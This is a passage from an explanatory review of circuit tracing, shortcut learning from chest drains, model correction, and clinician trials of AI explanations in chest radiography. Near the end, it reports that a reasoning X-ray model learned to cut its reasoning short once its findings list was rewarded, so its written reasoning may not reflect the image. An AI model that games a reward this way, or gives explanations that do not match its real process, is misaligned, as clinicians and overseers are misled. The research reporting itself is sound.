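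We can trace both circuits with ACDC's rule, testing the first map first and deleting any map whose removal changes the sum by less than 0.2. For B, removing the first map lowers the sum by 0.3, so we keep it, and we delete the second map because it adds nothing. For E, removing the first map lowers the sum by only 0.1, so we delete it, and we keep the second map because the network now depends on it. The two circuits share no maps, so their overlap is 0.

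### Samples, random runs and spare routes

Circuits pooled from many images also vary with the sample, as the repeated runs of Vi-CD showed. Rough estimates cause part of this variation. EAP-IG weights every step from the altered copy to the original equally, even where the activation hardly changes. Wu and colleagues' version, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activation changes. When they compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 sentences each, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

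Some programs also use randomness. An image editor such as RadEdit can produce a slightly different image of the healed lung each time it runs, and the circuit found using that image may change too.

Better estimates and repeated edits don't help when the network has several routes to the same answer. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such routes in GPT-2 on the task of completing sentences with the recipient's name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits they report had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit still chose the right name every time.

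Ordinary tracing should find more overlap, because it doesn't penalise reuse. A search that penalises reuse might also assemble a route that the intact network hardly uses. The test was also easy, because a circuit only had to score the right name above one other name, and guessing would succeed half the time. But "pneumothorax or not" is also a choice between two answers, so a chest X-ray model could have spare routes too.

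### Scoring that lets too much through

Lenient scoring adds to the problem because several incomplete circuits can pass, each missing different parts. A circuit consists of particular connections, but researchers often score it with every connection from its parts switched on. Suppose an attention head sends information about the lung edge to one later block and information about the drain to another, but the traced circuit includes only the lung-edge connection. Lenient scoring also lets the drain information through, so the circuit seems to explain more of the flag than it does.

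*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five language models. When each model ran on only the connections its circuits had in common, accuracy was between 12% and 62%. With all the other connections from the same parts switched on as well, accuracy was between 51% and 99%. In the largest model, this more lenient method added 85 percentage points.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying rule

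The main experiment in that study tested whether different circuits mean different computations. It used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. Makou and colleagues kept this rule fixed but varied how common the words were. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, drew three fresh samples for each, and traced a circuit for every sample with ACDC, which gave 75 circuits across the models.

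Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. The difference was small but statistically reliable in every model, so a researcher could have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

To check, Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections that appeared in only one condition and measured the improvement:

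transfer = average improvement on the other conditions / improvement on the connections' own condition

Transfer was between 81% and 97%, but it would be low if the added connections did something special for rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 points on their own condition and 73 on the others. They were also unstable, with only 1–2% of them appearing in all three samples for their condition. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping activations between bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

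One result from the largest model fits less well. Circuits traced with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits traced with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On a second task, about grammar, the gap reversed direction in four of the five models, which supports their explanation.

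The tests would mean little if they could never find a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start told the model either to copy a word from the text or to ignore the text and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks there did the reverse. These six models definitely had two routes, and the same tests detected them:

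| | Same rule, different word frequencies | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeats of one condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer between conditions | 81–97% | −6% |

An overlap of 0.37 between two conditions was therefore little evidence that their circuits differed, because repeats in that model overlapped by only 0.39. The overlap of 0.21 was informative because repeats in that case overlapped by 0.79 and the circuits didn't transfer.

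### Differences that were real

There are also natural examples of different computations producing similar outputs. Makou and colleagues cite Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who found that language models can repeat themselves in much the same way using different internal computations. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits for the name-completion task fall into families according to how the sentence is worded, and that the same attention head could carry different signals for different wordings.

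Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found circuit differences that matched differences in performance. Sun calls a model's circuits stable if they stay similar across the parts of a task, however a researcher divides it up:

stability = lowest value, over the ways of dividing the task, of the average similarity between two parts' circuits

Sun studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers, each one to eight digits long. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked the model's connections by importance, then compared the rankings. They formed about five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the answer. The model's accuracy on the two kinds also differed, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

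Noise in the tracing can't change a model's accuracy, so a difference in accuracy is useful independent evidence. The accuracy gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found between cases with and without chest drains would be such evidence, unless larger lung collapses in the patients with drains explain it.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a more worrying result. It traced the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance (0.015, where 1 is complete agreement), so they weren't different versions of one mechanism. However, a third of them had only ten connections out of 32,491, and many were probably too incomplete to behave alike. Makou and colleagues kept their settings fixed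 within each model, which may explain why their circuits were interchangeable.

### Keeping only the parts that recur

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Certified Circuits*, remove unstable parts instead of testing what they do. Their method works with any tracing program. For photographs, they used it like this:

1. Collect 50 images of one class.
2. Delete each image with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20, and find the circuit from the rest.
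3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Keep a part only if a statistical test shows that it belongs in the circuit in more than 95% of such runs.

The parts that pass come with a guarantee. If p is the probability of deletion and τ is the threshold in the last step, the result tolerates changes to r images:

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this is ln 0.55 / ln 0.6 = 1.17, so r is 1. An auditor could add, remove or replace any one image.

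The formula follows from the random deletions. A changed image can't affect a run that deletes it, and a run deletes all r changed images with probability pʳ, so the changes can lower a part's rate of appearance by at most 1 − pʳ. One changed image could lower the rate from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority of the runs, but two could lower it to 0.31. The guarantee is only that the part keeps its majority, since a part at 0.55 would no longer pass the 95% threshold.

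Tolerating one change in 50 images isn't much. Deleting 99% of the images would raise r to 59 but leave each run with half an image on average. With 1,000 images per class, each run would have ten on average, which Anani and colleagues found was enough for good circuits.

They tested the method on 100 classes from ImageNet with ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The stable circuits contained 34% of the network's maps, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits, and were more accurate:

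| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Stable circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool networks) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (objects from outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Each circuit was tested only on images from its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image a digital watch would score 100% on digital watches. The ImageNet-O images don't show objects from ImageNet's classes, so a score of 98% on them can't mean that the circuits recognised the right object. The improvement also nearly disappeared in a vision transformer, where the best accuracies differed by at most about two percentage points.

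The evidence for stability is stronger. When Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds, the circuits for a class had an average overlap of 0.97. The procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as finding one ordinary circuit, because the program scored each image once and reused the scores. ACDC and Vi-CD would probably be much slower, since each deletion depends on the previous ones.

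Anani and colleagues also looked at what the unstable parts respond to. For "digital watch", the stable maps responded to dials and watch faces, while many unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. For "African crocodile", the stable circuit kept a map for teeth and dropped one for a bird. These are only selected examples, but they suggest the filter can remove some shortcuts.

### Why a drain would pass

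The filter removes cues that matter in some samples of images but not in others, so a cue that is nearly always present passes it. Suppose an auditor applies the method to 50 pneumothorax images, 40 of them with a drain, the same proportion as in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set. A typical run keeps 16 images with a drain and four without, and images with drains are the majority in more than 99.9% of runs. If the model relies on a map for tubes, that map will score highly in almost every run and pass the filter.

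The filter is more likely to discard a map that affects predictions only for untreated patients. The map's score depends on which few untreated patients remain in each run, so it could easily miss the 95% threshold. The filter could then keep a map that responds to the drain and discard one that responds to the lung edge. Running the filter on untreated patients alone would avoid this, if the drain labels are correct.

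### Models trained again

The comparisons so far have been between circuits in the same model. Chest X-ray models also vary when researchers retrain them, as D'Amour and colleagues found for other kinds of model. *Individual predictions matter* (Zech, Forde and Littman, 2019) trained CheXNet, a well-known DenseNet for 14 findings, 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. For a typical X-ray, the highest of the 50 scores was about 12 times the lowest, yet the AUROC on a large test set varied little. Averaging ten models reduced the variation in scores by nearly 70%.

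Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 models on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays. Within each group of 50, the models differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In all but two cases, a model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best model in its group. But models in the same group gave conflicting predictions for some images, from 1.2% in one blood cell group to 50% in one breast ultrasound group.

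Explanations can also change when a network is retrained. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with different seeds or image orders, including a DenseNet-121 that detects oedema in MIMIC X-rays. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced an explanation. They scored consistency from 0%, when the classifier is always right, to 100%, when it can only guess. The average was about 33%, equivalent to the classifier being right 83% of the time. This is a strict measure, because a classifier could succeed by detecting a faint but regular difference between explanations that highlight the same region.

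None of these three studies traced circuits, so they don't show how often a circuit survives retraining. Stable AUROCs don't show this either. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports that the AUROCs of two chest X-ray models varied by no more than 0.001 between seeds, but copies of each model could still differ greatly inside. A researcher making a claim about DenseNets in general has to test several trained copies, though an auditor studying one particular hospital model doesn't need to.

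### Autoencoders trained again

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation, because two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features. Researchers usually match features whose directions are similar, for example those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The closest medical evidence comes from a model of clinical records, not images. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds, and cited 30% for language models.

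The SAE's settings can matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable at a sparsity setting of 64, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. Statistics from a single SAE predicted which of its features would recur (AUROC 0.87), so an auditor may be able to spot unstable features without training several SAEs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information a model needs for its predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually, but together they cover much the same information in each SAE, divided up differently.

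Chest X-rays could produce the same effect. One SAE might have a feature for lung edges and another for drains, while a second SAE might have one feature for lung edges with drains and another for lung edges without them. Patients A and B would share the lung-edge feature in the first SAE and no feature in the second, although both SAEs were applied to the same model activations. An auditor should therefore use one SAE for all the patients and check the result with another.

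### Controls for a chest X-ray comparison

Suppose an auditor finds that the circuits for pneumothorax patients with drains overlap little with the circuits for those without. These controls would help to show whether the difference is real:

1. Fix the tracing method, its settings and the circuit size before looking at the results, and use the same ones for every patient.
2. Trace each circuit at least three times, using new edits for a single patient or new samples for a group, and keep the connections that appear in most of the runs. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more.
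3. Compare the overlap between the groups with the overlap between repeats of the same group, and with random circuits of the same size.
4. Score each circuit with only its own connections switched on, using altered copies that show neither the pneumothorax nor a drain.
5. Test the circuits on the other group's X-rays.

The last of these is the most informative. Suppose the connections common to both groups detect half of the pneumothoraces in each, and adding the connections found only in patients with drains raises this to 90% for those patients. If adding them also raises detection to 88% in patients without drains, transfer is 38/40, or 95%, and the circuits probably differ because of the method. If detection rises only to 52%, transfer is 2/40, or 5%, and the model probably does something different for patients with drains.

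The auditor also needs to know that the tests can detect when an X-ray model uses two routes to the same diagnosis. One way to check is to add a small square, like those of Boland and colleagues, to half of the pneumothorax images and none of the healthy ones, then train a network on them. The network can use the square for half of the pneumothorax cases but needs the lungs for the rest. After confirming this by removing the squares, the auditor can run the same comparison on the two halves. If it finds no difference, then finding none between patients with and without drains would be weak evidence that the model uses the same route for both.

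## Telling disease from artefact, and correcting the model

Overlap shows whether a network used the same parts to process two X-rays, but not whether those parts respond to the disease. For example, if a network flags pneumothorax whenever it detects a chest drain, its circuit would pass all the controls for noise in the method, because the network behaves consistently.

### Four cases behind one flag

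Two flagged patients can have the same circuit or different ones, and the model can rely on the disease or on a shortcut:

| | The model relies on the disease | The model relies on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Same circuit | Both flags come from the edge of a collapsed lung | Both flags come from a drain |
| Different circuits | One flag comes from a lung edge, the other from a deepened angle at the base of the chest | One flag comes from a drain, the other from printed text such as "portable" |

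The bottom-left case shows healthy model behaviour, because a good model needs to recognise both signs. When a patient lies down, the escaped air tends to collect at the front and base of the chest instead of the top, where it deepens the angle beside the diaphragm. Some pairs also mix the columns. For example, the model flags patient B for a lung edge and patient C for a drain.

To distinguish the columns of this table, a researcher has to know what a feature stands for, change that feature, and see whether the diagnosis changes. A careful overlap measurement can distinguish only the rows. Disabling a circuit without knowing what it responds to doesn't distinguish the columns, because the flag would disappear in all four cases. Finding a feature that responds to drains isn't enough either, since a network can detect drains without using them in its diagnosis.

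### Crossing the disease with the drain

Drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together, so the researcher needs images in which they vary independently. These come from four groups of equal size: patients with both (like A), only a collapsed lung (like B), only a drain (like C), and neither. The researcher records the model's score for every image, removes the drain feature, and records the scores again. Then the researcher restores the drain feature and repeats the test with the lung-edge feature.

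One way to remove a feature is to subtract it from the activations:

z′ = z − (z·v)v

Here z is the list of activations, v is the feature's direction with length 1, and z·v is the strength of the feature in this image. Another way is to replace that strength with another patient's. These are the results for three invented networks, which flag any image whose weighted sum is above 0. Each one subtracts 1 and adds 3 for each cue it uses:

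| Network | Flagged at first | Flags lost without the drain feature | Flags lost without the lung-edge feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the lung edge only | A, B | none | A, B |
| Uses the drain only | A, C | A, C | none |
| Adds the two | A, B, C | C | B |

In the third network, either cue alone is enough to keep A's flag, so it is better to record the sums, which fall from 5 to 2 each time.

B and C also serve as controls. Removing the drain feature shouldn't affect B, who has no drain. But if the directions for drains and lung edges are 60 degrees apart, then z·v is 0.5 for B, and in the third network B's sum falls from 2 to 0.5, because removing the "drain feature" also removes half of the lung evidence. A useful second check is to erase the drain from C's X-ray. If that changes the score about as much as removing the feature does, the feature probably stands for the drain. But the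 edit can also change more than intended, as Afaq and Raza warn.

Many studies vary the artefact only in images that show the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), for example, trained networks on CheXpert and tested them with three sets of pneumothorax images: one with drains, one without, and one mixed. This can reveal missed cases like B, but detecting false alarms like C requires healthy images with and without drains.

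With all four groups, a researcher could compare the model's accuracy between them without examining its internals. This is often the right first step, and it would have exposed most of the shortcuts found so far. However, the groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Removing an internal feature avoids this problem because it compares the model's output for the same patient with and without that feature. It also identifies something a developer can try to correct.

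### Training when the labels can't help

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to correct a pneumothorax classifier in the hardest case. Their training set was 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the labels gave no basis for relying on the lung rather than the drain.

The images went through RAD-DINO, whose weights stayed frozen. It turned each X-ray into a list z of 768 activations, averaged over the image. Fel and colleagues trained only the last step, s = w·z + b, which they call the readout. If a drain shifts the activations by an amount δ along a direction v, the sum changes by δ(w·v), so w·v measures how much the readout relies on drains. They added the square of this number to what training minimises:

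loss = error on the labels + λ(w·v)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is the simplest of several versions they tested. It works by breaking ties between weights that give the same error. For example, a lung activation and a drain activation might both be 1 in every diseased image and 0 in every healthy one. With b at −3, any two weights that add up to 6 give diseased images a sum of 3 and healthy ones −3, so every such pair has the same error. The penalty is zero only if the drain's weight is 0 and the lung's is 6.

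All of this depends on having the right direction. It can't be calculated from the 1,152 images, because those with and without drains also differ in whether the lungs are sick or healthy. Fel and colleagues therefore used 600 training X-rays, with 150 patients in each of the four groups. They took the difference between the average activations for images with drains and for images without. Half the patients in each set had a pneumothorax, so the effect of the disease cancelled out.

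### Letting a language model pick the shortcuts

That method only works if someone has already thought of drains. Fel and colleagues also tried to find the shortcuts automatically. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated diseased from healthy training images. For each feature, they showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted, and asked for a score from 0 to 10.

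They did this with two sets of instructions. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax patient in the data had a drain, and asked how specifically each feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether each feature marked something that isn't itself evidence of pneumothorax but might go along with the label. Features that scored 8 or more counted as shortcuts. They found 24 shortcuts with the first instructions and 38 with the second, with 18 in common. Both groups included a feature for a drain crossing the lung. With the second instructions, they also found features for heart monitor electrodes, printed text along the top border, and the black strip at the bottom edge.

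Fel and colleagues then used the selected features in place of drain labels. They ranked the 600 balanced X-rays by how strongly these features were active, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax. They treated the top 40% of each ranking as having the shortcut and the bottom 40% as not having it, and discarded the rest. They then matched top images with bottom images to make 240 pairs, and used the average difference within the pairs as the direction to penalise.

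### The results

The test set had 100 patients, 25 in each group. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% when the same readout was trained on balanced data. Every type of correction closed most of this gap when it used the direction from the drain labels. Several corrected models matched or beat the balanced one when the directions came from the features Claude picked.

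The best results came from penalising several directions at once, usually eight. Fel and colleagues suggest that several are needed because drains vary in side, course and position, or because the selected features cover several different cues. Penalising a single direction can fail. For example, if a left drain raises one activation by 1 and a right drain raises another by 1, the average effect of a drain points halfway between the two. A readout with weights of 3 and −3 does not rely on that average, so the penalty is zero, yet a left drain adds 3 to the sum and a right drain subtracts 3. Also penalising the direction along which individual drains differ from the average forces both weights to zero.

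Fel and colleagues used the same method to find their extra directions, taking the main ways in which the 240 differences varied around their average. The resulting eight directions accounted for 98% of the length of the direction from the drain labels, compared with about 10% expected for eight random directions out of 768. Eight directions also worked better than one when the pairs came from the drain labels. So the models that beat balanced training probably did so more because of the number of directions than because of Claude's judgement.

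A probe trained to detect drains can be a poor source for the direction. Suppose a drain raises two activations by 1 each, but the second is much noisier. A good detector gives the first more weight, with weights of perhaps 1 and 0.1. A readout with weights of −0.1 and 1 is orthogonal to the detector's direction, but a drain still raises its output by 0.9. In an experiment with photographs of birds, readouts corrected with the difference between averages were right about 90% of the time in the worst group, compared with about 80% for those corrected with a probe's direction.

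### How much the experiment can support

Each patient accounts for four percentage points of a group's accuracy, so the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is fewer than six patients. Fel and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces random variation from training but not from the choice of patients. They also compared many corrections on the same 100 people, so a few might have beaten the balanced model by chance.

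Worst-group accuracy is also hard to interpret with such small groups, because it is the lowest of four noisy figures. A model that was right 66% of the time in every group would typically score about 56% in its worst group, and a coin toss would score about 40%. The balanced model's 56% therefore probably understates how good the model is. It is still a weak classifier, though, so matching it does not show that a model is good enough to use.

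The method also depends on drain labels, even though Claude never saw one. Fel and colleagues used them to assemble the 600 balanced X-rays and to choose the settings, including the strength of the penalty and the number of directions, so a hospital that didn't suspect drains couldn't have set up the experiment this way. The labels came from an automatic detector, and even a few errors would matter in groups of 25.

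The experiment also covers only one disease, one dataset and one encoder. The encoder was frozen and had only a single weighted sum on top, so there was hardly any circuit to trace or change. The experiment shows that a developer can make the last step ignore a cue that the rest of the network still represents. It does not show what would happen in a network that had learned to combine features of the lung and the drain in its earlier layers.

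The bird photographs provide stronger evidence that the principle works. Fel and colleagues trained a network to distinguish land birds from water birds, using training data in which every land bird had a land background and every water bird had a water background. The test set had 512 images, and the network's earlier layers were free to change. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% with ordinary training to between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. But a bird is easier to separate from its background than a drain is from the lung it is treating, because the drain often lies across the lung.

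Penalised information can remain in a network in another form, so after any correction a researcher has to fit new probes and repeat the crossed test with them.

### Other repairs, and how they overshoot

Kina and Petersen used a much simpler correction, rescaling scores separately for images with and without drains. This raised their DenseNet's AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 for distinguishing patients like B from patients like C. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set, a popular alternative, raised it to just 0.45.

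Rescaling has a practical drawback, which is that the program has to know whether each new patient has a drain. It can also go too far. Kina and Petersen tried it on a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained network that they kept frozen:

| Comparison | AUROC before rescaling | AUROC after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and drain against neither | 0.899 | 0.731 |
| Disease only against drain only | 0.640 | 0.895 |

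The comparison that used to be harder is now the easier one, most likely because the model now treats a drain as evidence against a pneumothorax. If the drain no longer affected the score, the two comparisons should be about equally hard, unless the collapses in one group are easier to see. A model that treats drains this way would be better at finding untreated patients like B but worse at noticing that A's lung hasn't re-expanded, which doctors check before removing a drain.

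Training on edited images can also help correct a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on real X-rays together with copies to which their editor had added one disease. Its AUROC improved by 3–19% on images from the NIH and MIMIC datasets, and by 1–11% for five of six diseases on images from elsewhere. It also largely stopped raising its scores for diseases that the editor hadn't added. But because each copy contained only one added disease, the classifier learned to underestimate any disease when another was present, though only as a tendency. They call this negative shortcut learning, and suggest adding several diseases to the same image or recalibrating the scores.

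A model can also use disease as a shortcut for predicting devices. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier kept predicting support devices after an editor had removed them from the image, probably because it had learned to treat effusions as evidence of devices. Retraining on edited images reduced the problem. Xing and colleagues similarly used edited images to make an effusion classifier less dependent on projection.

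All of these methods require information that the original labels lacked. Boland and colleagues' teacher network needs images without the shortcut, and the other methods need balanced groups, drain labels, or an editor that can separate the drain from the disease.

### Cues that are neither disease nor artefact

A drain is clearly not a collapsed lung, but other cues are harder to classify as disease or artefact. Technicians often use a portable machine for patients too ill to stand, so traces of that machine and signs that the patient was lying down are real evidence of illness. Cooke and colleagues argue that training a model on many diseases at once makes it more likely to use such cues, because a sign of general illness helps to predict nearly all of those diseases.

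Even sound evidence can do harm. At Mount Sinai, a model that detected the ward's portable machine could correctly start from the ward's pneumonia rate of 41% instead of the emergency department's 33%. But the doctor reading the score already knows that the patient is on a ward. If the doctor adjusts for that again, the estimate rises from 41% to about 50% because the same fact has been counted twice. The cue would also mislead at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

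A model may also need information about how an X-ray was taken to interpret it correctly. The heart looks larger when the rays pass from front to back, because it is then further from the detector. If two hearts look equally wide, the model should therefore give the front-to-back image a lower score for cardiomegaly. A model that uses this projection as a sign of illness would give it a higher score. To tell the two apart, a researcher could shift only the projection features towards front-to-back, hold the features for the heart's outline fixed, and check whether the score falls or rises, since the direction matters more here than whether the score changes at all.

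Diseases that occur together raise the same difficulty. After retraining, Cooke and colleagues' classifier still reported an enlarged heart in images with added oedema more often than radiologists did. They point out that this makes clinical sense, since heart failure is the usual cause of oedema in the lungs. A doctor might want the model to infer an enlarged heart from oedema, or might want independent readings of the two to compare.

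An automatic search for shortcuts still requires these decisions. Both sets of instructions that Fel and colleagues gave Claude classed as spurious any signs of how the X-ray was taken, and the general set also classed diseases that merely tend to occur together as spurious. This is reasonable for pneumothorax, but a readout that ignored the patient's position entirely might miss some collapses, because escaped air collects in different places in standing and lying patients.

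A conditional rule may suit such cues better than a ban. Fel and colleagues applied one to ordinary photographs, training a single readout to recognise golf balls from the tee when there was one, and from the ball otherwise. In photographs with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the readout's output by about 27%, and hiding the ball by about 7%. A similar rule might let a chest X-ray model use projection to judge heart size but not to predict pneumonia. Doctors would have to decide which uses of each cue to allow for each disease.

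## What circuit evidence could add in a clinic

If an auditor can show that a model flagged patient C because of a drain, this helps C only if somebody acts on it, either the doctor reading the X-ray or someone who can correct or reject the model beforehand. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have given doctors circuit evidence. But several trials have tested heatmaps and written explanations, and their results suggest that it is risky to rely on the doctor to act on such evidence.

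### Doctors shown a biased model

The most relevant experiment is by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each case, the clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no help with two cases, a model's predictions for six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague for one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

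The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One of them, described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how this changed with each kind of model, here in percentage points:

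| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, even though they correctly showed that the model was using areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions. To do that, a clinician has to realise that bones highlighted on the heatmap suggest a faulty prediction, and then overrule the model. A traced circuit would be harder to read than a heatmap, so there is little reason to expect doctors to do better with one.

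This was an online survey, and the participants were younger than average. Clinicians might examine a heatmap more carefully when a real patient is involved, although they would have less time.

### Explanations that persuade

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with a suggested finding: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with text and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

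Overall, the type of explanation did not significantly affect participants' accuracy. But when the classifier's suggestion was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with both together. They still liked text best, and they thought the model was less accurate when it came with heatmaps than with text, although the same classifier had made all the suggestions.

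Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than if they had seen no explanation. An explanation might correctly describe a hazy patch at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Circuit evidence could mislead in the same way, because a model can use a real sign of illness and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

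Explanations did help when good ones came with right suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions. In those cases, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. But a doctor with a new patient doesn't know whether the explanation's quality matches the suggestion's.

Boxes drawn around the suspicious area also make advice more persuasive. In another randomised experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw boxes, and the rest saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, the physicians who saw boxes were more accurate (92.8%, against 85.3%). When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with the typical X-ray, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians who saw boxes accepted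 the advice more quickly whether or not it was right. Everyone saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than none.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

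### Two more favourable results

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a larger benefit. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI scans. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw GPT-4's standard output, with little or no explanation, were 5.0 points more accurate, but that difference could have been due to chance.

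Spitzer and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their figures give this limited support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), so those radiologists had better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was not significant in cases where GPT-4 was either right in all formats or wrong in all of them.

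A smaller study, *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested NV-Reason-CXR, a chest X-ray model that writes out its reasoning before it lists its findings. Two radiologists read ten X-rays three times each, first without AI, then with a list of findings, and finally with the full reasoning and a draft report. For abnormal X-rays, their average time fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to 2.5 with the full reasoning. By then, however, they had already read each X-ray twice and could paste in the draft report. They rated the reasoning highly, but the study doesn't report whether it made their diagnoses more accurate.

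The way Myronenko and colleagues trained the model calls for caution about what its reasoning shows. In the final stage, they rewarded it for a correct list of findings in the right format and penalised it for writing too little. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning reflected the image. They added the length penalty because the model had quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was right, which suggests it didn't need much of the text to produce the list.

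### What 51 studies measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and diagnosis improved in 23 of 34. Some of the improvement in diagnosis probably came from the models' predictions rather than the explanations. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons were right about 82.5% of brain scans on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

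Only six of the studies explicitly tested safety, for example by deliberately including wrong predictions. Two of these, with 10 and 16 participants, found that explanations helped. Only four studies took place in or close to real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received COVID-19 predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for their own patients' chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

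### The argument for relying on validation

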